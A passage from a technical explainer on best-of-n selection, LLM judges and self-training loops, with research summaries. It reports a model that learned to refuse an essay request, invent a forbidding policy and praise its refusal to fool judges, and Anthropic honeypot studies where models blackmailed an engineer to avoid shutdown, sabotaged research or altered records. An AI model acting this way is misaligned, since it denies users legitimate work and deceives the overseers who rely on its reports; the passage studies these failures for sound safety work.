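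The two results don't contradict each other, as Sriraman and Block acknowledge. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on rare answers whose true quality is very different from the judge's estimate, and rare answers have little effect on a win rate. Suppose one selected answer in 50 tells the user to forge a receipt to cover for the friend. That lowers the win rate by at most two percentage points, the same as if the answer had been dull. Average quality would fall much further if the panel gave such advice a heavily negative mark. Win rate is a reasonable measure for ordinary moral advice, but average quality with heavy penalties is safer for sensitive prompts, where a single bad answer can do serious harm.

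Over-selection remains possible under either measure, so Sriraman and Block propose that the developer draw N candidates, take the top-scoring 1/M of them, and pick one of those at random. With N at 64 and M at 16, the developer would pick from the top four. In the invented-law example, the chosen answer would cite the law 16% of the time instead of 47%, and would average about 73 marks instead of 63. Increasing N to 640 with the same M would expand the pool to the top 40, which would make the estimate of the top sixteenth more accurate without making the selection stricter.

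### A model that fooled the second judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can also learn to deceive a second judge, one kept out of the selection as a safeguard. The researchers followed Gao's design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, and trained smaller judges on its scores for about 164,000 answers. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others were trained to imitate the gold standard's reasoning and reasoned in writing first. After training, both kinds agreed closely with the gold standard on a fixed test.

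The team then used the judges to train three small language models by reinforcement learning. With the judges that scored immediately, most of the models eventually got the maximum score from their own judge while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Using larger judges only delayed this. Giving the judge a list of criteria that the gold standard had written for each prompt didn't prevent it either.

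With the reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores rose as well, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Neither set of scores would have shown a developer that anything was wrong, but the researchers found a problem when they read the answers of a Llama model trained this way. It had learned to refuse requests and then praise its refusals. When a user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade it. It then added a marker suggesting that the answer was over, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

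Rewriting the gold standard's instructions to warn against the trick didn't help. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. On the creative-writing section of a popular benchmark, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of the time. That put it ahead of Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model.

Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without showing them the gold standard's reasoning. Models trained with those judges scored well only with their own judge and poorly with the gold standard. This suggests that the first set of judges had learned the gold standard's blind spots along with its reasoning. A judge is therefore a poor check on another judge that learned from it.

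A single round of best-of-n carries less of this risk than reinforcement learning, which can start from a very rare behaviour and strengthen it over a thousand steps. Best-of-n can only pick an answer that the generator already writes often enough to appear among the candidates, and an ordinary generator will almost never invent a policy and then praise itself for obeying it. Milder forms of the trick are much more common, such as ending advice about the friend by claiming to have weighed every consideration fairly. A judge that rewards that claim would select for it from the first round, and further rounds could strengthen it.

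### Choosing how many candidates to draw

A developer can check for over-selection before training. For a few hundred prompts, the developer generates as many candidates as the largest n under consideration, perhaps 64, and has two judges score them all. The developer then repeatedly draws random subsets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 to see which candidates would have been selected at smaller values of n, without generating more answers. Huang and colleagues used the same technique with 20,000 answers per prompt.

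For each n, the developer selects winners with the first judge and records the average score that each judge gives them. Both averages should rise at first. The developer should stop at the n where the second judge's average levels off, even if the first judge's is still climbing. In the invented-law example, if the second judge recognised that the law was invented, its average would level off between 8 and 16 candidates and fall well before 64.

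The second judge should come from a different model family, since reward models inherit values from their base models, and neither judge should have been trained on the other's outputs. Even then the two may share errors, as Kohli's nine judges did, so answers may not improve even when both scores rise. People should therefore compare some of the winners at the chosen n with winners at a smaller n, without knowing which are which. If they don't prefer the winners from the larger n, the extra selection isn't worthwhile. Reading the winners can also expose tricks that the scores miss, as it did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

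Scores alone won't reveal the bias in the first worked example, where quality kept rising while the wording changed. The developer can also compare how often features such as length, confident wording, refusals, agreement with the user and the verdict itself appear among all the candidates and among the winners. If 25% of the candidates sound confident and 64% of the winners do, either confident answers are better or the judge favors the wording itself. To find out which, the developer can add or remove the confident wording in a sample of answers, leave everything else unchanged, and score both versions. If the score changes by as much as the typical difference between candidates, the developer should correct the judge or lower n.

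Soft selection suits training sets well because no single user depends on the answer to any one prompt. Choosing at random from the top four of 16 answers makes no answer more than four times as likely as it was before selection. The judge ranks the chosen answer above a new one about 85% of the time, compared with 94% for the top answer. The developer gives up some of the gain for more varied training data and a smaller risk of over-selection.

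Penalties for uncertainty are harder to use on moral questions. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. Because the network predicts poorly on unusual answers, the researchers subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward model's score. On primary-school mathematics, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. Jinnai and colleagues instead give each candidate a bonus for its average similarity to the others. Models trained on pairs of better and worse answers chosen by this rule outperformed models trained on pairs from plain best-of-n.

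Both methods favour typical answers, which is sensible when unusual answers are usually wrong. On the difficult reasoning tasks, Yu and colleagues got their best result, 22.1% accuracy at n = 512, by ignoring the reward model and choosing the least unusual answer. But in the expenses example the good answers are unusual (2 in 16), and the typical answer is the thin one that selection is meant to replace. A strong penalty on unusual answers would reject the good ones along with the one with the invented law. A developer who uses such a penalty should tune it on prompts where evaluators have already marked the rare good answers, and weaken it if those answers are no longer selected.

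## Training on the kept answers, and how far that has lifted a model

After selection, a developer has a small set of kept answers and a much larger set of rejected ones. The developer can train the model to imitate only the best answer to each prompt, or every answer that passed. Other methods also use the rejected answers, or try to reproduce the full range of answers that best-of-n would give. The choice affects how much of the gain from selection the trained model keeps.

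### Imitating the kept answers

The developer fine-tunes the model to imitate the best answer to each prompt, using the usual loss, −log p(y* | x). This would reproduce best-of-n exactly with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, but it can fall well short with realistic amounts of data. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best of eight answers to dialogue and summarisation prompts and saw only marginal improvement.

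The developer can also use the same loss to train on every accepted answer. The target is then the generator's own distribution with the failures removed. Its KL divergence from the original distribution is ln(1/p) nats, where p is the share of answers that pass. This keeps more variety than training on only the best answer to each prompt, but it gives a barely adequate answer as much weight as an excellent one.

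Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested this method on mathematics. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems and trained on the correct ones. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on three tests rose from 23.6% to 52.3%. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method that also uses the incorrect answers, reached 56.3%. Training only on correct answers improved accuracy faster at first, but the model's answers soon became less varied and GRPO overtook it.

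The two results are compatible. Xiong and colleagues had an exact answer key and drew fresh answers from the improving model in every round, while Gui and colleagues trained on a fixed set of winning answers. Moral advice has no answer key, so a single round of training on it is probably closer to what Gui and colleagues did.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that a model trained only to imitate good outputs never learns why the others were bad. If the generator often invents a legal duty to report the friend, training on the kept answers never shows it that this is a mistake.

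Imitation does still discourage the rejected answers indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Let g(y) be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make answer y more likely. If the developer trained on all the model's own answers without filtering them, these pushes would cancel out on average. It follows that, at the start of training,

average g over kept answers = (1 − p) × (average g over kept answers − average g over rejected answers).

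When 12.5% of answers pass, the average kept answer differs from the model's average answer by 87.5% of the gap between passing and failing answers. When 78% pass, it differs by only 22% of that gap. Training on the kept answers therefore improves the model slowly when most of its answers already pass, however accurate the judge is.

### Learning from the losing answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a winner y⁺ and a loser y⁻ for the same prompt. Its loss is

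−log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that copy. The loss falls as the winner gains probability relative to the loser.

The weakness of this approach is that it controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the winning and losing answers. If the winner becomes 10 times less likely and the loser 10,000 times less likely, the ratio still improves a thousandfold. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones.

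Their remedy, BoNBoN, combines pairs with imitation. They first work out how large the gap between winner and loser should be if the model is to match best-of-n. By the earlier formula for how best-of-n changes each answer's probability, the log-ratio of winner to loser, averaged over the best and worst of n answers, should rise by

(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

This comes to 5.5 for n = 4 and about 18 for n = 8. One part of the BoNBoN loss penalises the squared distance from this target, following a method called IPO. The other part trains the model to imitate the winner, which stops the winner's own probability from collapsing. Both parts aim at best-of-n, so the developer doesn't have to trade one against the other.

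With eight answers per prompt, BoNBoN produced a model that won about 85% of comparisons with the original model, close to the 89% that best-of-8 achieves in theory. DPO and IPO could reach similar win rates, but only with much longer answers, sometimes nearly twice the original length. Because the same reward model picked the training answers and graded the results, the experiment shows how well the model imitated selection but not whether people would find its answers better.

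Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared these losses in a more sensitive setting in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They work at Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash. For each reply, their judge predicts whether the user will, for example, gain an insight, complain or come back another day, and combines the predictions into one score. The team took the chatbot's lowest-scoring replies in real conversations, had the same model write alternatives, and paired the highest-scoring candidate with the lowest. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with several losses and tested each version on 1,500 simulated conversations.

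On predicted user retention, models trained with a loss that used a frozen copy of the original model all beat the best-of-n policy that supplied their training data. Training to imitate the winning answers did worse than that policy, as did training with ORPO, a pairwise loss without a frozen copy. Training on pairs can thus make a model score higher than the policy it learned from, which is useful but becomes risky if the judge is wrong. The IPO version scored well on predicted retention, but the researchers read its conversations and found that its replies had collapsed into a repeated filler word.

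The trained models also failed to reproduce some effects of selection. Simulated users agreed with the chatbot more often under best-of-n, as the judge's score was designed to encourage, but training either lowered that rate or left it unchanged. Zhu and colleagues can't tell whether the drop reflects less flattery or a weaker bond with the user. Retention is also a questionable measure of good support, since people may return to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear, so the experiment is better evidence about how losses differ than about how to improve advice.

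Pairs need extra care on moral questions because the model learns every difference between the winner and the loser. If the winning answer about the friend's expenses recommends reporting him and the losing answer recommends silence, the model learns to favor reporting as well as whatever made the winner better argued. A developer who wants to improve the reasoning can pair answers that reach the same recommendation.

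### Matching the best-of-n distribution

BOND, from Sessa and colleagues, treats the best-of-n distribution as a target and measures the trained model's distance from it in both directions:

(1 − β) KL(π_BoN ‖ π) + β KL(π ‖ π_BoN).

Here β is a weight between 0 and 1. The first term is large when the model rarely writes an answer that selection would often pick. Minimising it trains the model to imitate the selected answers, but can make it spread its probability too widely, including over poor answers. The second term is large when the model often writes answers that selection would rarely pick. Minimising it alone can make the model settle on one kind of good answer, such as always giving the friend a deadline, and drop the others.

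To reduce the second term, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward of roughly log u for each, where u is the share of the original model's answers that that answer matches or beats. The developer estimates u by sampling more answers from the original model. Moving from the 1st percentile to the median raises the reward by 3.9, while moving from the median to the 99th raises it by only 0.7. The training therefore mainly discourages bad answers, which suits sensitive prompts.

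On a summarisation task, equal weights brought the model closer to best-of-n by both measures, while imitation alone produced lower-ranked summaries. Sessa and colleagues then applied a version of the method to Google's Gemma models. For a given divergence from the original model, it achieved higher reward than standard reinforcement learning did at four settings, and it also did better in side-by-side comparisons. The researchers didn't test moral questions.

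*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of training on the kept answers can at best match best-of-n from the original model. BOND gets past this limit by updating the model it samples from during training. If a model already matches best-of-2 from the original, picking the best of two of its answers is equivalent to best-of-4 from the original. With perfect training, four such steps would match best-of-16 without ever drawing 16 answers to a prompt.

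### What to compare the trained model with

A claim of lift needs several comparisons on new prompts, all by the reference standard. Suppose the panel that marks answers to questions like the one about the friend gives these averages:

| Answers | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Generator, one try | 60 |
| Generator, best of 16 by the judge | 69 |
| Generator with guidance, one try | 72 |
| Trained model without guidance, one try | 66 |

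Training raised the model's score by 6 marks. If the developer trained on best-of-16 winners without guidance, that is two-thirds of the 9 marks that selection gained. A developer who can spare the extra computation would still get better answers by running selection on every question.

If the developer instead trained on guided answers, the score to compare against is 72. The model has kept half of what the guidance added, and leaving the instructions in the system prompt would work better. Without this comparison, a developer could credit the training with an improvement that a paragraph of instructions already produces.

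The developer should also train a second model on the same number of randomly chosen candidates. If its average rises to 64, most of the gain came from further training on the topic or from the guidance, and selection added only 2 marks.

### Ten thousand good decisions

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, is a rare test of how several of these choices affect ethical behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found that models from many developers sometimes acted unethically in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. The researchers tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured it on three kinds of honeypot scenario, which tempt the model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The original model took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

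The team began with training data that closely resembled the test. Claude generated tens of thousands of honeypot scenarios, and the team sampled the model's responses to them. A language model judge then discarded the responses in which the assistant took the unethical option. The team fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts, or 30 million tokens (words or parts of words).

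Every transcript showed the right decision, yet the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. The team also tried filtering by the score of the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF. This score is finer-grained than a pass/fail test, but filtering by it did even worse. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about appropriate behaviour in such scenarios.

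The next experiments used removed guidance with the same filter, testing instructions about honesty, transparency, uncertainty, established norms, deference to people and how to handle unjust rules. The most effective version combined several of these, telling the model to acknowledge uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. Training on the resulting answers cut misalignment to about 3%, and increasing the data to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

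Two sample transcripts, both of which pass the filter, show what the instructions changed. In the one written without them, an assistant that assesses damage to ships has the chance to sabotage a rival system. It discusses vessel safety and its own goals at length, then rules out sabotage in a single sentence. In the one written with them, an assistant has the chance to falsify performance data. It lists its obligations, recognizes that the change would be falsification, acknowledges that it is being compared unfairly, and decides to raise this through proper channels.

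Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, attributes the 3% result to rewriting the responses to include deliberation about values, but the full paper makes clear that the result came from instructions during sampling. The difference matters because the team tested rewriting separately, on another dataset, and found a much larger effect.

### Advice to people with dilemmas

In the second dataset, the assistant advises a user who faces a dilemma. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, as the friend's colleague could protect him by keeping quiet. These conversations are very unlike the honeypot tests, in which the assistant itself has to act and can use tools.

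In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should act without human approval in more cases. The approval rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers have begun to exploit the delay it causes. The assistant declines to name a threshold, explains who should help set one, and suggests automatic action for measures that are easy to reverse and human approval for those that could disrupt service. It also asks whether faster approval would solve the problem.

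To build the dataset, Claude drafted scenarios based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. It then improved the prompts and wrote responses under instructions to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the response to fit that section better.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate |
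|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22% |
| Honeypot responses, filtered by verdict, 30M tokens | 15% |
| Guided honeypot responses, same filter, about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| Guided honeypot responses, same filter, 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, 3M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without improving the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without rewriting the responses | 19% |

Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts. The advice also gave the best overall result on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots had improved the test score but had not improved results on that assessment by as much.

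Training on scenarios that resemble the test has a serious drawback, because a developer could mistake a narrow fix for a general one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on the synthetic honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

### Choosing a draft or improving it

The last two rows of the table compare training on unrevised and rewritten advice, which bears on what selection can achieve. The model that wrote the unrevised advice already had instructions to follow the constitution, but training on that advice reduced misalignment by only 3 percentage points. Training on rewritten drafts of the same kind brought the rate down to about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the data and was trained on it, so the improvement didn't require a stronger teacher. The model could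 produce much better material by revising a draft against a standard than by writing an answer from scratch.

Best-of-n can only return a draft that the generator has already written, while an editor can add what the draft lacks. But the experiment doesn't show that rewriting beats selection, because the team didn't try selecting among the advice drafts. A fair test would give both methods the same computation. A rewrite takes roughly as much writing as a second draft, plus the computation needed to read the constitution, so it should be compared with the best of two or three drafts. Even with a perfect judge, the best of two drafts is on average only 0.56 standard deviations better than a single draft. Rewriting would have to beat that gain both by the reference standard and in its effect on honeypots.

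When a model rewrites answers, a systematic bias in its editing can affect the whole dataset, whereas in selection a bias only tilts the choice among candidates. Kutasov and colleagues combined the two methods for another dataset, of documents about the constitution. They had Claude rewrite each draft, then scored the results and filtered out the weaker ones.

### Why the verdict filter achieved so little

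Filtering may have left the model little to learn, because most responses already passed. The paper doesn't give the pass rate on the training scenarios, but if the model behaved there as it did on the tests, 78% of its responses would have passed before training. Filtering would then have moved the distribution by only 0.25 nats, and by the earlier formula each kept response would have pushed with 22% of the difference between passing and failing. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because a model that imitated the filtered set perfectly would never take the unethical option in such scenarios. The weak push helps explain why training stopped so far short of that.

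Differences between the training scenarios and the tests explain much less. Guided responses to the same synthetic scenarios lowered the rate to about 3%, so the scenarios were similar enough to the tests. The advice conversations resembled the tests much less but worked even better.

The best-supported explanation is that the filter assessed only the decision. The 15% and 3% results came from the same kind of scenario, the same filter and about the same amount of data. The results were similar when the team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset. The difference was in the content of the responses, which the judge had not assessed. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model learns more from good reasons than from good decisions alone.

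Besides changing the reasons, guidance made the responses less like those the model would write unprompted, so training on each one changed the model more. One of the team's variations suggests that this has an effect of its own. During training, they placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses. That instruction normally makes misbehaviour more common, but they report that training on good behaviour in spite of it reduced misalignment further.

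To test the role of reasons in small models, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to put its final answers to mathematics questions in a box, then checked whether it did the same on other subjects. Trained on examples alone, the model boxed 10.3% of its answers to non-mathematical questions. When each training answer began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%. But when the answers began instead with an irrelevant sentence, which described the question as one of a larger set, the rate still rose to 62.5%, which the researchers can't explain. Much of the benefit of adding text may therefore be unrelated to its meaning.

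Their other experiments are closer to moral advice. They trained a similar model on answers to everyday questions about food, pets and pest control, some of which explained why animal suffering matters. They trained another on answers that made the same practical recommendations but gave ordinary practical reasons in place of those explanations. The model trained with the moral explanations showed more concern for animals on new prompts. This supports the idea that, at least in small models, the content of the reasons has an effect beyond that of simply giving a reason.

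Filtered answers may also pass on other tendencies of the model that wrote them. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update from 2026, describes fine-tuning a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 general prompts. The model blackmailed people in a honeypot test when the training answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this behaviour largely disappeared when the answers to the same prompts came from other model families. Replacing Gemini's answers to 540 prompts that had led to role-play also removed the blackmail. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, so the remaining answers evidently carried the tendency too. In self-training, every kept answer comes from the model whose behaviour the developer wants to change, so this could limit how well any filter works.

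Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found something similar when they fine-tuned an OLMo model on 25,000 examples. They removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a habit, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For most habits, this did no better than removing 10% at random. Refusing harmful requests was the exception. In a separate test, they mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, known to cause broader misbehaviour, with 6,000 harmless ones. A language model judge found nearly all the harmful examples, and removing what it flagged cut the misbehaviour from 18.7% to zero. Filtering can therefore work well when a distinct set of examples causes the problem, but it works poorly when the habit is part of how the model already behaves as an assistant.

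The procedure that would matter most for the question about the friend is to rank several responses to each scenario by the quality of their reasons and train on the best. None of these experiments tests it. Kutasov and colleagues filtered on a verdict instead. Their 15% result is evidence against relying on a coarse judge, but it does not show how much best-of-n could achieve with a judge that recognises good reasoning. The preference-model result suggests that such a judge may be hard to find.

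They also measured how often the model took unethical actions, which is different from the quality of its advice. The original model already behaved acceptably 78% of the time on these tests, so the experiment didn't make an occasional success common. They compared the trained models with the original, but not with the original under the same instructions, so it is unclear how much of the guidance's effect the training preserved.

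### How far the results reach

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They caution that other developers' models and training systems may respond differently. They also can't fully explain why some of the methods work, and they don't expect the methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards in later reinforcement learning.

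The tests cover a limited set of situations. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original blackmail evaluation, but the company doesn't treat this as proof of safety. A model that no longer blackmails people could still do what agents did in Anthropic's follow-up study of simulated deployments, where they altered records, hid a change to computer code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf.

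The recent models' scores cannot be attributed to the advice dataset alone, because Anthropic also changed other parts of training. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. Adding unused tools and more varied system prompts to the reinforcement learning exercises also helped a little. They attribute the original problem to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat. In their account, when the model faced an unfamiliar task involving tools, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story.

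The gains lasted when the team continued with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Other kinds of later training may erode them. De la Fuente and Conmy started with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on Claude's answers to behave better in honeypots. They then trained it on its own answers to ordinary questions. At the worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement. A version that had first been trained on documents about the intended values lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

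Mixing the ordinary answers in from the start worked better. The model kept its improved behaviour and recovered most of the scientific reasoning ability it had lost when trained on Claude's answers. Ordinary answers from another Claude model did not restore that ability. In the smaller experiments, too, models trained on their own explanations kept more of their reasoning ability than models trained on explanations by GPT-4.1, but learned the intended behaviour less strongly. Self-training therefore does less damage to a model's existing abilities, though the kept answers may teach it less than a stronger model's would.

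## Repeating the loop with STaR and expert iteration

One round of self-training can teach a model only what its kept answers contain. Expert iteration repeats the loop, using the trained model to write the next set of candidates. If the model has improved, each round starts with better candidates than the last. But the judge's faults also carry over between rounds, and moral questions have no answer key that would reveal them.

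### How STaR works

Zelikman and colleagues begin with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with known answers, and about ten worked examples of reasoning towards an answer. Each round of STaR goes as follows:

1. With the worked examples in its prompt, the model writes out its reasoning on every question and then gives an answer.
2. A program checks the answers against the key and keeps the reasoning that led to correct ones.
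3. For each question the model got wrong, the developer adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint. The model tries again, and the program keeps the new reasoning if it ends at the correct answer.
4. The developer deletes the hints, so the model appears to have got there unaided.
5. The developer fine-tunes the original model on all the kept reasoning.
6. The fine-tuned model returns to step 1, and the rounds continue until accuracy stops rising.

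Step 5 always starts from the original model, so only the kept reasoning carries over from one round to the next. The team did this to avoid overfitting.

The loop uses hints because the model learns nothing from questions it fails, so without them it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. On a five-option test of common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On primary-school mathematics, hints raised the score only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Addition problems show the effect of repetition most clearly. Before training, the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round with hints it got 32% right, and after 16 rounds it scored 89.5% on sums of up to five digits.

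### When there is no answer key

STaR's filter checks only the final answer, so it works well only if poor reasoning rarely leads to the right answer by luck. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts are sound and always reach the accepted answer, while the rest are unsound and end in a random guess. On an arithmetic problem, where a guess is almost never right, nearly all the attempts the filter keeps are sound. On a question with five options, 23% of the kept attempts are unsound, and on a question with two, such as whether to report the friend, 43% are. Zelikman and colleagues say the method struggles with yes-or-no decisions and call filtering out bad reasoning an open problem.

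A judge that reads the reasoning can catch some of what a verdict filter misses, but there is still the problem of what to put in the hint. In mathematics the hint is a fact. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, had models explain the known answers to hard mathematics problems. The explanations contained more correct steps than the models' ordinary attempts. The models also found them more probable than solutions written by experts, which made them easier to learn from. ExPO prefers reasoning c₁ to reasoning c₂ on a question q if

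π(a* | q, c₁) > π(a* | q, c₂),

that is, if c₁ makes the model more likely to give the correct answer a*.

On the expenses question, a* would be whatever verdict the developer had chosen, and the formula would measure only how strongly an argument favours it. A model can write a fluent case for reporting him or for staying silent, depending on which verdict it receives as a hint. The experts who argued opposite sides for MoReBench earned nearly equal scores. An argument written to fit a verdict is a rationalisation, and Zelikman and colleagues call their hint step "rationalization". Once the developer deletes the hint, the argument appears in the training data as the thinking that produced the verdict.

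A developer can gauge how serious the problem is by trying a hint for each verdict on a sample of prompts. If the judge passes arguments for either verdict about equally often, the hint determines the verdict in the training data. A safer hint would mention something the failed answer left out, such as the user's own exposure, and leave the verdict open.

### How quality and bias compound

Rank the original model's answers to a prompt from worst to best, and let u be the share of them that a given answer beats. One random answer ranks below that point with probability u. The best of n ranks below it only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. If training imitates the winners perfectly, uⁿ now describes a single answer from the new model. In the next round, all n of the new model's answers rank below the same point with probability (uⁿ)ⁿ, or u^(n²), and after k rounds the probability is

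u^(nᵏ).

This is the probability for the best of nᵏ answers from the original model, so k rounds of best-of-n equal one round of best-of-nᵏ. Sessa and colleagues base the repeated version of BOND on this rule.

Two rounds of best-of-4 therefore match best-of-16, using 8 candidates per prompt instead of 16. Sixteen rounds of best-of-2 would match best-of-65,536, which is about 10 nats from the original model, using 32 candidates per prompt.

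A judge's bias compounds in the same way. The table shows repeated rounds of best-of-4 with three judges. One is perfect, and the other two are the flawed judges from the earlier examples. The first flawed judge gives confident-sounding answers a 10-mark bonus, and the second always gives the top rank to an answer that cites an invented law.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Marks, perfect judge | Confident answers, judge with the bonus | Answers citing the invented law, judge it fools | Marks, judge fooled by the invented law |
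|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One answer | 60 | 25% | 1% | 60 |
| 1 | Best of 4 | 70 | 45% | 4% | 69 |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 78 | 64% | 15% | 72 |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 83 | 77% | 47% | 63 |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 88 | 85% | 92% | 44 |

With four candidates per prompt, the judge picks an answer citing the invented law on only one prompt in 25, which a developer could easily accept. After four rounds with the same judge, the model would cite the law in 92% of its answers.

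In practice, a model learns to imitate the selected answers imperfectly, so the compounding is slower. On a summarisation task, Sessa and colleagues compared repeated best-of-2 and best-of-4 with training towards a single best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 target. The reward levelled off with the single targets, soonest for the smallest n, but kept rising with the repeated ones. At any given divergence from the original model, both approaches earned about the same reward. Repetition therefore moves a model further along the same curve of reward against divergence, possibly as far as the point where over-selection sets in.

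Pass/fail judges behave differently. Repeating the loop averages out their random errors but not their systematic ones. Let a(y) be the probability that the judge accepts answer y, and let π₀ be the original model. If each new model perfectly imitates the accepted answers, then after k rounds the model gives answer y with probability proportional to π₀(y)·a(y)ᵏ. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and 2% of the original model's answers are good. If the judge's errors are random each time, the share of good answers rises to 16%, 62% and then 94% over three rounds. If the judge always accepts the same tenth of the bad answers, the share reaches 16% in the first round and stays there, because the new model writes only answers that the judge accepts.

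### Where a repeated loop ends up

The last formula implies no change if the judge accepts every answer. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found something close to this. They gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then fine-tuned each generation on the previous one's answers to questions about personal dilemmas. The traits mostly held steady or faded, in some runs over 20 rounds. In the rare cases where a trait grew, the answers usually became less coherent, and one model eventually wrote almost nothing but emojis.

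The result changed when they trained on pairs with DPO, always marking the latest model's answer as better than the original model's. Traits then grew reliably as long as each round continued from the previous round's weights. When each round started from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The preference was fixed in advance rather than decided by a judge, but the contrast suggests that drift comes mainly from selection pressure that builds up in one set of weights, and much less from self-training itself.

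In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved, for the simple case of linear regression, that a model repeatedly trained on data filtered by a fixed, biased judge converges on the judge's own estimate, whether or not that estimate is correct. The judge accepts a data point if it lies close enough to what the judge's estimate predicts. Apart from sampling noise, each round multiplies the distance between the model and the judge's estimate by a factor below one. A stricter filter speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the estimate the model converges on.

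For example, answers about the friend could range from 0 (only loyalty matters) to 100 (only honesty matters). The evaluators think the right balance is 50, the judge's ideal is 60, and the model starts at 20. If each round halves the distance to the judge's ideal, the model moves to 40, 50, 55 and 57.5. It matches the evaluators' view after two rounds and moves further from it with every later round.

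Yi and colleagues saw similar patterns in larger systems. They trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the tenth of its images that a judge model scored as most realistic. With a judge trained on 60,000 real images, quality improved quickly and then levelled off somewhat below that of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker judges, quality levelled off early or got worse. A small language model that wrote news summaries also improved and then levelled off, but the same loop without a filter brought no real gain.

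The theory assumes there is one true answer. On a moral question, the evaluators may accept a range of positions, but repeating the loop could still narrow the model's answers to the one the judge scores highest.

### STAR-S and the value of showing the rules

*STAR-S* applies a STaR-style loop to safety. The team trained two 14-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-14B, using 5,000 safety prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and 1,000 general requests.

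With each prompt, the model gets five safety rules, covering law and ethics, dangerous information, creators' rights, privacy, and sexual or graphic content. It also gets five general rules, including being helpful and presenting both sides of controversial topics. On the safety prompts, the team usually starts the model's reasoning with a flawed opening that the original model wrote without the rules, and the model has to correct the mistake. If it still fails to refuse a harmful request, it tries again with a hint that the request is harmful and that its reasoning may contain errors.

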